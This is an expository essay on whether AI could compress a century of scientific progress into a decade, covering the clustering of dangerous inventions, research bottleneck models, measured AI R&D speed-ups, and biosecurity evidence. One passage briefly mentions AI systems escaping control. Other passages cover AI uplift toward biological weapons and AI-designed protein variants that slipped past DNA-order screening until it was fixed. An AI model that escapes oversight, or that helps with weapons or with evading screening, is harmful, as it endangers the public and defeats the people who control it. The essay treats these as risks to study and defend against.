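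Materials science matters for armour, hypersonic missiles and stealth aircraft. An AI system predicted nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds, which would have taken researchers 160 years to find at their previous rate of about 2,500 a year. But someone still has to work out how to make each material, test whether it does anything useful and learn to produce it in quantity, so the predictions do not amount to 160 years of progress in armour.

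The three examples are well-known successes on tasks that suit computers, so they are weak evidence that whole fields have advanced by decades. They are better evidence that new advances can badly surprise planners. As Generous and colleagues note, an analyst ten years earlier would have had no sound basis for predicting these advances within a few years.

They also describe a change in costs, which they liken to "scientific strip-mining". Six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, cost about $1.4 million a year and might, on a very optimistic view, find one promising new way to factor large numbers, a problem whose difficulty protects much of modern encryption. AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate methods in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At those prices, AI would be the better investment even if each of its attempts were a million times less likely to succeed.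 But the approach works only if some of the attempts can succeed and checking an answer takes little time or money. A computer can verify a factorization instantly, but testing new armour requires firing real shells at it.

In November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, and saw no sign that AI yet let small groups threaten a nation's survival. They warn that other countries would keep such a breakthrough secret, which is a fair point but makes the claim hard to test. They also recommend a large AI computing facility for the national laboratories, so their employer would gain if the government accepted the argument. However, the argument about the two clocks depends mainly on construction schedules, which are documented.

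### A calculation of clustering

Slow institutions might cope if dangerous inventions came one at a time, but faster research would crowd them together. Suppose, for illustration, that a century of ordinary progress brings an average of four destabilizing inventions, arriving at random, and that society needs ten years to absorb each one by building defences and agreeing on rules.

At the ordinary pace, a decade brings 0.4 of these inventions on average, and the chance of two or more is about 6 percent. At ten times the pace, a decade brings four on average, and the chance of two or more is about 91 percent. (If the average is m, the chance is 1 − (1 + m) × e^(−m).)

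This comparison makes the ordinary pace look safer than it is, because it compares a tenth of a century's inventions with all of them. Over a full century at the ordinary pace, there is a 63 percent chance that at least two inventions arrive within ten years of each other. The two paces differ much more in the chance that three or more arrive that close together.

| Chance that a ten-year span brings | One decade at the ordinary pace | Some point in a century at the ordinary pace | A century in a decade |
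|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more inventions | 6% | 63% | 91% |
| Three or more inventions | 1% | about 16% | 76% |

Some overlap between problems is normal, and it occurred in the twentieth century. Acceleration would mainly increase the number that accumulate at once.

The result depends heavily on how long society takes to absorb an invention. If institutions also sped up tenfold and needed only one year, the chance of two or more dangerous inventions arriving within that year would fall back to 6 percent. If they needed five years, the chance of two or more in that time would be 59 percent. The number of dangerous inventions matters too. With one per century instead of four, the chance of two or more in the compressed decade would be only 26 percent. The pace of research matters less, at least within the range of the earlier estimates. With four per century and the less favourable growth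 formula, which gave about 70 years of progress in the decade, the chance would still be 77 percent.

Inventions do not arrive independently, and the links between them could make them arrive closer together or further apart. A single advance might make several others possible, as Drexler expected of automated design. There may also be a backlog of discoveries that could already have been made. Generous and colleagues cite research by Jamshid Sourati and James Evans, who found that important discoveries in materials can come more than a decade late when the people who hold the relevant ideas have no close connection to each other. An AI system that knew all the fields could work through this backlog quickly. But if one invention requires factories that only an earlier one makes possible, the two will arrive in sequence however fast the design work goes. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves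 expect nanotechnology to come late in the technology explosion.

Fields would also accelerate by different amounts. If half of the dangerous inventions lay in fields that did not speed up at all, the chance of two or more in the decade would drop from 91 to 65 percent. But uneven acceleration would also change the order in which inventions arrive. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan and colleagues warn that offensive capabilities could arrive before the defences and safeguards needed to counter them. Their example is AI models that can help with biological weapons appearing before developers have adequate ways to prevent misuse. A different order could just as easily help if protective fields sped up most.

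The illustration also assumes a steady pace, whereas progress in the conservative projection starts slowly and then accelerates. If a century of ordinary progress brings four dangerous inventions, that projection would bring an average of 0.8 in its first three years and eight in its last five. Governments would get some warning, but would then face many more dangerous inventions close together.

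### How overlapping problems make one another worse

Several dangers at once could be harder to handle than the same dangers in succession, because they can interact. In the illustration, a century's dangerous inventions form eight pairs on average. At the ordinary pace, only about one and a half pairs consist of inventions that arrive within ten years of each other, but in a compressed decade all eight do. The dangers in many pairs would have little to do with each other, but they would still compete for the attention of the same few people. Robert Kennedy complained in the 1960s that the American secretary of state already had at least five jobs and a dozen crises a week.

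Fear of falling behind is another link. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how competition rewards whoever cuts corners on safety, so more careful countries and companies lower their standards to keep up. If several powerful technologies were emerging at once, a government that was ahead in one could still fear losing in another, and would have a reason to hurry in all of them.

The balance of power might also become unstable. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Thucydides' Trap, the idea that a leading power may go to war while it still has the advantage over a rising rival. Generous and colleagues suggest that a lead of several months in AI could become a massive strategic advantage, which might tempt the lagging country to attack its rival's AI infrastructure. They also worry about weapons that are hard to trace, such as sophisticated cyberattacks or diseases that are slow to show symptoms. A government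 that suffered such an attack during another crisis might blame the wrong enemy. Cunningham and colleagues note that rapid change could also give political elites within a country a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture the institutions that are supposed to respond.

Measures against one danger can also increase another. Generous and colleagues favour preparing many different kinds of attack so that the United States could always retaliate, but they acknowledge that this could set off a destabilizing arms race. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of merging all advanced AI development into a single project, which would ease the pressure to cut corners but could give a few people enormous power.

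Such conflicts are central to the risks Dario Amodei describes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Building AI carefully takes time, which democracies may feel they cannot spare if authoritarian states are close behind. The AI tools that democracies develop to resist those states could be used for tyranny at home. Overreacting to the threat of biological terrorism could lead to a surveillance state, and mass unemployment could leave governments facing all of this amid public anger. Amodei is most daunted by the number of risks and the need to deal with them all at once.

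Most of the essay concerns the dangers of AI itself, including systems that escape control and people who use them to kill or seize power. But Amodei argues that even a world that solved those problems would face others, which might come quickly if science advanced by a century in a decade. His examples, mostly not weapons, include much longer lifespans, attempts to raise human intelligence that leave people less stable, and digital copies of human minds. If he is right, many of the problems that arrive together would not be covered by any arms-control treaty, and some would result from advances that people had welcomed.

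Amodei still thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively and carefully, and he hopes trustworthy AI could help anticipate and prevent some of the problems. Chan and colleagues likewise acknowledge that AI could speed up work on safety and that progress in areas favouring defence could make the world more stable. Overlap between dangers can even be useful when one precaution works against several of them. Better ventilation and stockpiles of masks, for example, would protect people against both engineered and natural plagues.

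## The view that experiments, equipment and adoption keep the pace slower

The case for clustering weakens quickly if research speeds up less than tenfold. In the illustration with four destabilizing inventions per century, a threefold pace would give a 34 percent chance of two or more in a decade, compared with 91 percent at a tenfold pace. Many who doubt that a century of progress could fit into a decade accept that AI will become very capable. They doubt that this is enough, because some research steps take time however clever the researcher is, and an invention changes little until people use it.

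### The arithmetic of the part that stays slow

If AI does a fraction f of the work on a project instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the project takes 1 − f of its former time, so it goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, and automating 90 percent gives a tenfold speed-up, just enough to fit a century of work into a decade. If AI did that 90 percent ten times as fast as people rather than instantly, the whole project would go only about five times as fast.

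Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much extra processors can help. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies it to people working with AI agents. In Liang's model, the slow part is human judgment on questions the agent's training does not cover. People also stay involved because agents are unreliable. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has only a 37 percent chance of finishing a hundred-step job without a mistake.

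One objection is that f can rise, because AI systems keep taking over more kinds of work and researchers can redesign projects to avoid the slowest steps. Liang concedes that if the model fails, the most likely reason would be agents that can learn during a task. The formula sets a limit for a given division of labour but doesn't predict how long that division will last.

### Jones's model of research

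The economist Benjamin Jones developed a fuller version of the argument. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large set of tasks and asks three things about any field: what share of the tasks AI can perform, how productive it is at them, and how badly the remaining tasks hold up the whole. He combines the tasks in a special kind of average:

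rate of progress = constant × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

Here r is the output of a single task, and θ (theta) sets the strength of the bottlenecks. If θ were 1, this would be an ordinary average, and high output on one task could make up for low output on another. When θ is negative, the weakest tasks count most. For example, if two equally important tasks each have an output of 1 and AI raises one of them to infinity, the average rises only to 2 when θ = −1.

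Jones sets θ to −1 in most of his examples. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor had earlier estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found it negative in every one, with a median of about −1. But they studied the effect of changing the people on a team, which may be a poor guide to the effect of changing the machines.

With θ = −1, his results imply that infinitely productive AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1/q², where q is the share of the research budget that originally went to tasks AI cannot do. The table compares this with the simpler limit, 1/q, and assumes that machines of all kinds now account for a third of research spending.

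| Tasks at which AI becomes infinitely productive | q | Simple limit (1/q) | Jones's limit (1/q²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of what machines do now | 5/6 | 1.2 times | 1.44 times |
| Everything machines do now | 2/3 | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| The same, plus 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 2 times | 4 times |
| The same, plus 50% of human tasks | 1/3 | 3 times | 9 times |
| The same, plus 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 15 times | 225 times |

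A tenfold acceleration therefore requires AI to take over slightly more than half of what human researchers do, however good it is at its own tasks. As AI takes over more than that, the productivity gain it needs shrinks. If it took over 80 percent of human tasks, machines would need to become only about ten times as productive as they are now. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data centre" would fall short of a tenfold pace if most of the work happened outside the data centre.

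The last row of the table is surprisingly high for a sceptical model because automation has two benefits. Automated tasks no longer cause delay, and the laboratory can spend the money it saves on the tasks that remain. That money helps if the remaining task is running more assays, since the laboratory can hire more technicians, but not if the task is waiting for mice to grow old. When more money can't shorten the remaining task, the simple limit is the better guide.

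Jones says a superintelligent system could enormously speed up pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking, but might only modestly speed up drug development and particle physics, where experiments take up a large share. He points out that a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. Similarly, AlphaFold greatly sped up the prediction of protein structures without speeding up drug design as a whole very much.

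The disagreement with MacAskill and Moorhouse is largely about the value of θ. Their correction for laboratories amounts to setting θ to 0, which means that enough extra thought can always make up for missing equipment. Jones's estimate implies a limit to what extra thought can achieve without more equipment.

He adds that the economy has bottlenecks too, because slow industries hold back average prosperity even if others advance quickly. This is a good argument against explosive economic growth but a weaker one against the rapid arrival of dangerous inventions. A new weapon needs progress in a few fields, and stagnation in housing or childcare would not delay it.

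### Research steps that must follow one another

Spending more on a bottleneck helps only if more people or machines can work on it at the same time. The economist Philip Trammell examines this condition in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). The paper starts from a difference between research and manufacturing. A company that builds a second identical factory gets twice as many goods, but two teams that write the same paper have produced only one useful paper.

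Suppose that improving a machine takes twelve month-long rounds of testing, and that each round depends on the result of the last. One team would need a year. A thousand teams could test a thousand variants each month and choose better ones, which might save a few rounds, but they would still have to run the remaining rounds one after another. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory, whose productivity would not double in ten minutes no matter how many of today's engineers joined the project.

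Standard growth models have no such ceiling, so enough researchers can produce any rate of progress, even if doubling the workforce less than doubles the rate. In Trammell's model, useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the amount that people or AI systems can use at once with current tools. He calls those tools parallelization technology. One example is an accurate simulator of a production line, which lets engineers test many changes simultaneously. Another is software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

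AI research has such limits too. Training a model takes a long series of calculations, and later steps need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more training runs side by side, but shortening each run takes faster chips or better methods. According to Chan and colleagues, the largest runs can take three months or more, though developers can partly get around this by improving an existing model after its main training. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid duplicating one another's work and keep up with one another's results. They couldn't test every possible model, because one with ten trillion parameters could take 2^(10 trillion) different forms even if each parameter were a single bit.

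This changes the test for an intelligence explosion. On the usual account, once AI does all the research, the returns to research effort, r, decide the matter, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. Trammell agrees that an r below 1 rules out an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. But an r above 1 no longer guarantees one, because the outcome also depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual conclusion stands.
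- If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the technology itself, progress still explodes, but more slowly.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely.

Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technology explosion. Copies of an AI system start with the same knowledge and need no years of training, so the ceiling might jump when they replace human teams. Each copy could also become a better researcher, a gain that does not depend on the number of copies. But he points out that nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to see when extra agents stop helping. Even the least explosive outcome on his list could bring a century of progress in a decade,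 if the new steady rate were ten times the old one.

### Biomedical research, task by task

Biology is a good place to test these ideas, since Amodei expects it to move ten times as fast and Jones's argument suggests that it will lag. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, divided a research project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the result. They searched for published reports of how much AI had sped up each kind of work, and extracted 20 figures from 16 publications. These are some of the results they cite:

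| Work | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|
| Writing an encyclopedia-style article on a scientific topic | 75–300 times |
| Identifying which genes differ in activity between samples | 120–140 times |
| Running a complete study on existing data, with no laboratory work | 150–300 times |
| Analysing measurements of individual cells | 2–4 times |
| Taking a drug from initial research to the preclinical stage | 1.3–2 times |
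| Making a set of 20 chemical compounds with a robotic system | 1.7 times |
| Engineering a protein, including shipping delays | 1–2 times |
| Isolating colonies of microbes by robot | over 20 times |

The figures fell into two groups, one below threefold and one far above it. Hebenstreit and colleagues took twofold as a realistic gain across all tasks from the AI of 2025. They assumed that a much more advanced future system would bring gains of 100-fold in thinking and 25-fold in laboratory work, gains that developers had already reported on particular tasks.

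They then applied these numbers to a made-up three-year project with 24 months of thinking and 12 months of laboratory work, including 3 months of biological processes that nobody can speed up. The AI of 2025 would cut the project to 19.5 months. The future system would cut it to 3.6 months, a tenfold gain, and the biology would take up more than four-fifths of that time. Even infinitely fast AI could not finish in less than 3 months, so the largest possible gain is twelvefold.

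A tenfold pace in biology is therefore possible on these assumptions, but it depends heavily on how much of the project is spent waiting for biological processes. If none of the 12 months in the laboratory could be shortened, the project would take just over a year, a threefold gain. Studies that follow tumours in animals, or patients after treatment, would be closer to this case than experiments on cells in dishes.

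Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers to compare the estimates with projects they had led, which had taken six years on average. All seven who answered on experimental design thought a 100-fold gain was too optimistic. Seven of eight said the same about generating hypotheses, and seven of eight thought a 25-fold gain in carrying out experiments was too optimistic. The researchers found large gains more plausible for ethics approvals, writing and publication. All eight considered the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools at least a moderate limit.

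Eight people are a small sample, and researchers may underrate systems they have not yet seen. The published speed-ups have the opposite bias, because developers tend to report their best results on favourable tasks. Some of these figures also measure how many experiments a robot completes per day, not how soon any one experiment finishes. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately set aside the possibility that simulations will replace biological experiments, which is the main way AI could overcome the limits they describe.

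Some of the delay is institutional. In one cited study, peer review took 17 weeks, although a reviewer spends only about six hours on a paper in each round. Ethics approval takes between 50 and 138 days on average. Nobody can make cells divide much faster, but institutions could choose to shorten these waits, and a secret weapons programme would skip many of them.

### Adoption as the slow step

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place the main bottleneck even later, after the research is finished. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and diffusion, in which people and organisations change how they work to take advantage of those products. Methods can advance in months, but they expect diffusion to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners gained little from swapping a steam engine for an electric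 motor, and saw large gains only after they had redesigned buildings and jobs around the new source of power.

They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are costly. One of their examples is a program that the health-software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but was much less accurate in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then the doctor had little need for a warning. Such failures show up only when the software is used in real hospitals, and learning from that use takes time however capable the software is.

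By late 2026 AI was improving so fast that this position needed restating. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep growing quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. They also say that AI has improved enormously at tasks whose results a computer can check but less at open-ended tasks, and that this gap is widening.

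This argument is strong for hospitals, schools and the economy as a whole, but weaker for weapons. A dangerous invention does not need millions of users, since one government laboratory or one determined group may be enough. Armed forces also adopt new weapons slowly, but even a prototype can frighten a rival. Protective measures, however, often work only after a whole society has adopted them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will be slow, and MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that research will be fast, the lag between threats and defences would be longer than if both were fast.

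### What has sped up so far: AI research

The best measurements come from the AI companies themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Results were uneven across types of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing the complex code that serves finished models to users. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's earlier figures, more than half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed a person to step in.

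Chan and colleagues report that the share of approved code written by AI at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. By August, AI was finishing 26 percent of research and development work there with only high-level supervision. If that work had become instant and nothing else had changed, research could have gone at most about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since AI also helps with the rest of the work, or smaller, since the automated work may have been the least important.

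METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure directly how fast AI itself is improving, which shares of tasks do not show. Anthropic gave it unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's main finding was that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, and found no bottleneck that would clearly stop it from going further. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

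The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short posts that was still growing in late 2026. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused the change. Anthropic's acceleration, in late 2025, may be a later case of the same one-off gain from reasoning training. If so, the doubling is weak evidence of AI speeding up its own development.

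A second measurement is more dramatic and even harder to interpret. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, so a lower loss means a better model. In November OpenAI published the loss for 13 models, tested on OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss, usually expressed as the logarithm of perplexity, had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February, roughly seven times as fast.

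That does not mean research went seven times as fast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. So much of the drop in loss could be a backlog of ordinary human work. Loss also doesn't measure the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code, as Anthropic's chief science officer notes in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

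Two indexes of overall ability do not show the sharp break that appears in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use long outputs. A controlled experiment would help, but METR (2026) explained in July why comparing researchers' output with and without AI is so difficult. Much of the evidence therefore comes from researchers' own estimates.

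The most reasonable reading of this evidence is that AI research has sped up about twofold, well short of tenfold, and there is real doubt about how much of that AI caused. But the speedup is recent, and the share of work that AI can do, which matters most in Jones's model, has been rising quickly.

### Mathematics and the laboratory sciences

Mathematics has changed the most. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and in October published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. An average result took about as much computation as one of OpenAI's commercial reasoning products uses in three hours. Other OpenAI systems disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, and OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can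 break down in finite time. That proof took as many as 10,000 agents.

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos, also gives a rare before-and-after record, a public table where mathematicians list the largest known network for each of 126 combinations of constraints. Between January and early October 2026, contributors replaced records 192 times, changing 80 of the 126 entries. The log for earlier years is incomplete, and these figures do not prove that AI caused the surge. But the table covers the kind of problem that suits AI best, because a computer can propose an answer, check it exactly and try again without waiting for anything outside the machine.

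Even there, a new bottleneck has appeared, because people need longer to review the results and fit them into the rest of mathematics than it takes to produce them. DeBardeleben expects a similar change in other sciences, with ideas becoming plentiful while measurements, trustworthy conclusions and accountable decisions stay scarce. He acknowledges that better AI should make it easier to choose and interpret experiments, but reasoning cannot supply measurements that nobody has made, and time on particle accelerators and telescopes is limited.

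The laboratory sciences have produced no comparable burst. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a company that found a drug candidate for pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 18 months instead of the usual five or six years. The 18 months cover only the work before trials in people, which take years. In materials science, one automated system cut a heating step from between two and six hours to ten minutes.

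Greatly speeding up one step of a project can shorten the whole project much less. One commercial laboratory that customers operate remotely claims to produce publishable data 90 times as fast as usual, in a day instead of three months, but by its own figures the time to publication fell only from about two years to one. All of these laboratory results date from 2025 or earlier, so better models may since have improved on them, but models cannot remove the waiting that the experiments themselves require.

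### Where the dangerous technologies fall

Cyberattacks belong with mathematics and software, because an attacker can write code, run it and learn within seconds whether it worked. Their development should therefore speed up first and most.

Much of the design of an engineered pathogen can happen on a computer, but finding out whether a new virus spreads or kills as intended takes living cells and animals. In Liang's model, AI helps more with applying existing knowledge than with making new discoveries. If that is right, known pathogens are a nearer concern than new ones. The control software for drone swarms could improve as quickly as other software, but factories still have to build the aircraft.

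The remaining technologies look much closer to the slow group. Nuclear weapons are an old invention, and a country that wants many more of them lacks fissile material and production plants rather than ideas. A missile shield needs sensors, interceptors and flight tests. Atomically precise manufacturing still depends on difficult laboratory work with individual molecules, and using space resources takes rockets and heavy equipment.

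On present evidence, these technologies would not all speed up together. Software threats would come first, and anything that needs long experiments or new factories would come later, perhaps much later. This counts against clustering, but it may not hold permanently, because several of the slower technologies are held back by the same lack of laboratory capacity, precise instruments and robots that can build more of both. If AI and automated industry removed that bottleneck, those technologies could start to advance at the same time.

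## Biological weapons and cyberattacks: whether defence keeps up

AI already helps both attackers and defenders in biology and computer security, so both fields can serve as tests of whether defence keeps up as research accelerates. Software research is among the fastest kinds of research, and laboratory biology is among the slowest.

### What AI adds in the laboratory

AI overtook specialists on written questions in early 2025. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of virology experts at troubleshooting problems in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). Brent and McKelvey argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that AI models could already guide motivated people towards a biological weapon. Sceptics answered that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain through practice and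 can't easily write down.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on harmless tasks requiring some of the skills needed to produce a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

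Nine successes are too few to rule out a real benefit. The participants with AI did better than those without it at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The participants found YouTube more helpful than any of the AI models.

AI helped much more with work that needs only a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than novices using them.

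Faulty plans, as well as limited practical skill, contributed to the poor laboratory results. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, an American research institute, found this by going through the participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI. One task began with a planning step that required no laboratory work. The original analysis implied that 56 of the people with AI had got this step right, and only 12 finished the task, so practical skill looked like the main obstacle. But *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that only 29 had started the laboratory work with a workable plan, and that the AI had often given wrong advice. Of those 29, 12 (41 percent) succeeded.

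The 29 were probably more capable than the rest, so better advice might not have brought everyone up to that rate. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most. If bad advice was a large part of what held novices back, the 2025 trial is a poor guide to what they could do now. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) call inexperience a weak form of protection, because the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic laboratory skills.

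There is less evidence about trained people. Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates 16 hours to write a plan for a difficult virology procedure. Six had only the internet, and twelve also had Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's 2026 models. The plans written with AI were significantly better, but none was complete, and they averaged 4.3 errors serious enough to make the procedure fail. The groups were small, and nobody had to carry out the plans.

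Anthropic now treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known biological or chemical weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the company judged that the model could not yet replace the scarce experts needed to make new weapons of these kinds. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of the same judgement about an earlier model, calls for more trials with people and for independent assessments. That seems reasonable, since Anthropic is judging the safety of a product it wants to sell.

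Scientists may be a greater concern than novices. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for worrying biological research. Trained people have less to learn and can better spot bad advice, so even modest help could matter more.

### New designs and the screening of DNA orders

All these trials concern biology that somebody already understands. A century of progress in a decade would also bring new organisms, and AI has begun to design them. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), Samuel King and colleagues used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. Such viruses might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics. They are among the simplest viruses known, yet only 16 of the about 300 designs tested in the laboratory worked,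 so laboratory testing remained essential.

People who want to turn a design into an organism usually order the DNA from a company. Many of these companies compare each order with a list of known dangerous sequences. AI can weaken this defence by proposing proteins that might do the same job as a dangerous one but have sequences different enough that the screening software may miss them.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025), Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used AI to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, and many passed the screening software. Before publishing, they alerted the people who run the software and helped them fix it. The updated programs caught, on average, 97 percent of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

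Wittmann and colleagues predicted the function of the redesigned proteins by computer and did not make them, so the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) goes too far in saying that the proteins kept their function. The fix is still encouraging. Screening is one of the few biological defences that are mostly software, so companies can install an improvement without waiting for a clinical trial or a new factory. The fix does not stop orders placed with companies that do not screen, and the 3 percent that slipped through could matter if someone tried many variants.

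Another option is to limit the biological data AI learns from. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND proposal for tiered access, which would let only legitimate scientists obtain the data most open to misuse. Drug companies already keep much of their data private, so the proposal would mainly affect universities and research institutes. It would also slow science, including research into cures.

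### Mirror life

Many scientists doubt that an adequate defence could exist against mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both.

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria and on funders not to pay for the work. Some of the 38 had previously worked towards making mirror cells. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape much of the immune response of people, animals and plants. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be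 able to attack it either. Doctors might be able to treat individual patients with drugs, but nobody could treat a whole forest or ocean that way.

The same scientists expected that making a mirror bacterium would take at least another decade. AI could shorten that, though much of the remaining work is in the laboratory. In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror organisms, but the recommendation does not bind governments. Researchers also disagree about how close they can safely come to making a living mirror cell, because individual mirror molecules could make useful, long-lasting medicines.

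Agreement was easier because the warning came years before anyone could build the organism, and because few laboratories had much to lose by stopping. If decades of invention were compressed into a few years, there would be less time for such warnings, and many dangerous inventions would have sponsors more eager to pursue them.

### Where a vaccine's time goes

A vaccine is possible for most pathogens, and COVID-19 shows how much AI could shorten the wait for one. Moderna's vaccine received its first American authorisation 342 days after Chinese scientists released the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020.

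| Stage | Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 days | Nearly all of it |
| First batch and preparation for trials | 63 days | Planning and analysis, and some laboratory work |
| Trials in people, up to authorisation | 277 days | Recruitment, paperwork and analysis, but not the wait for immune responses and infections |
| Large-scale manufacture | Began during the trials and continued for years | Factory design and quality control, but much less of the construction |
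| Delivery | Continued for years | Planning of routes and supplies, but not the injections |

Instant design would have brought authorisation of Moderna's vaccine forward by two days, or about 0.6 percent of the total time. That figure understates what AI could offer against an unfamiliar disease. Moderna could work quickly because researchers had spent years studying related viruses, and AI might supply some of that groundwork when it is missing. Better designs could also fail less often in trials. But trials took four-fifths of the time to authorisation, and part of that time was spent waiting to see which participants fell ill.

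Delivery was even slower. At the end of 2021, a year after regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 group of wealthy democracies backed in 2021, aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days after a pandemic threat is recognised. It would do this mostly by moving work to before the outbreak. Researchers would develop and test prototype vaccines for each major family of viruses, and hospitals would keep trial networks ready. Regulators could then judge a new version partly by the immune response it produced, instead of waiting for thousands of volunteers to encounter the disease. AI could help choose the prototypes, but governments would still have to pay for trials and idle factory capacity in years without a pandemic.

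Gregory Barnsley and colleagues estimated in a 2024 modelling study that meeting the target for COVID-19 would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths. With more manufacturing and stronger health systems, the estimate rose to about 11 million. Much of the benefit therefore depends on what happens after scientists have a working vaccine.

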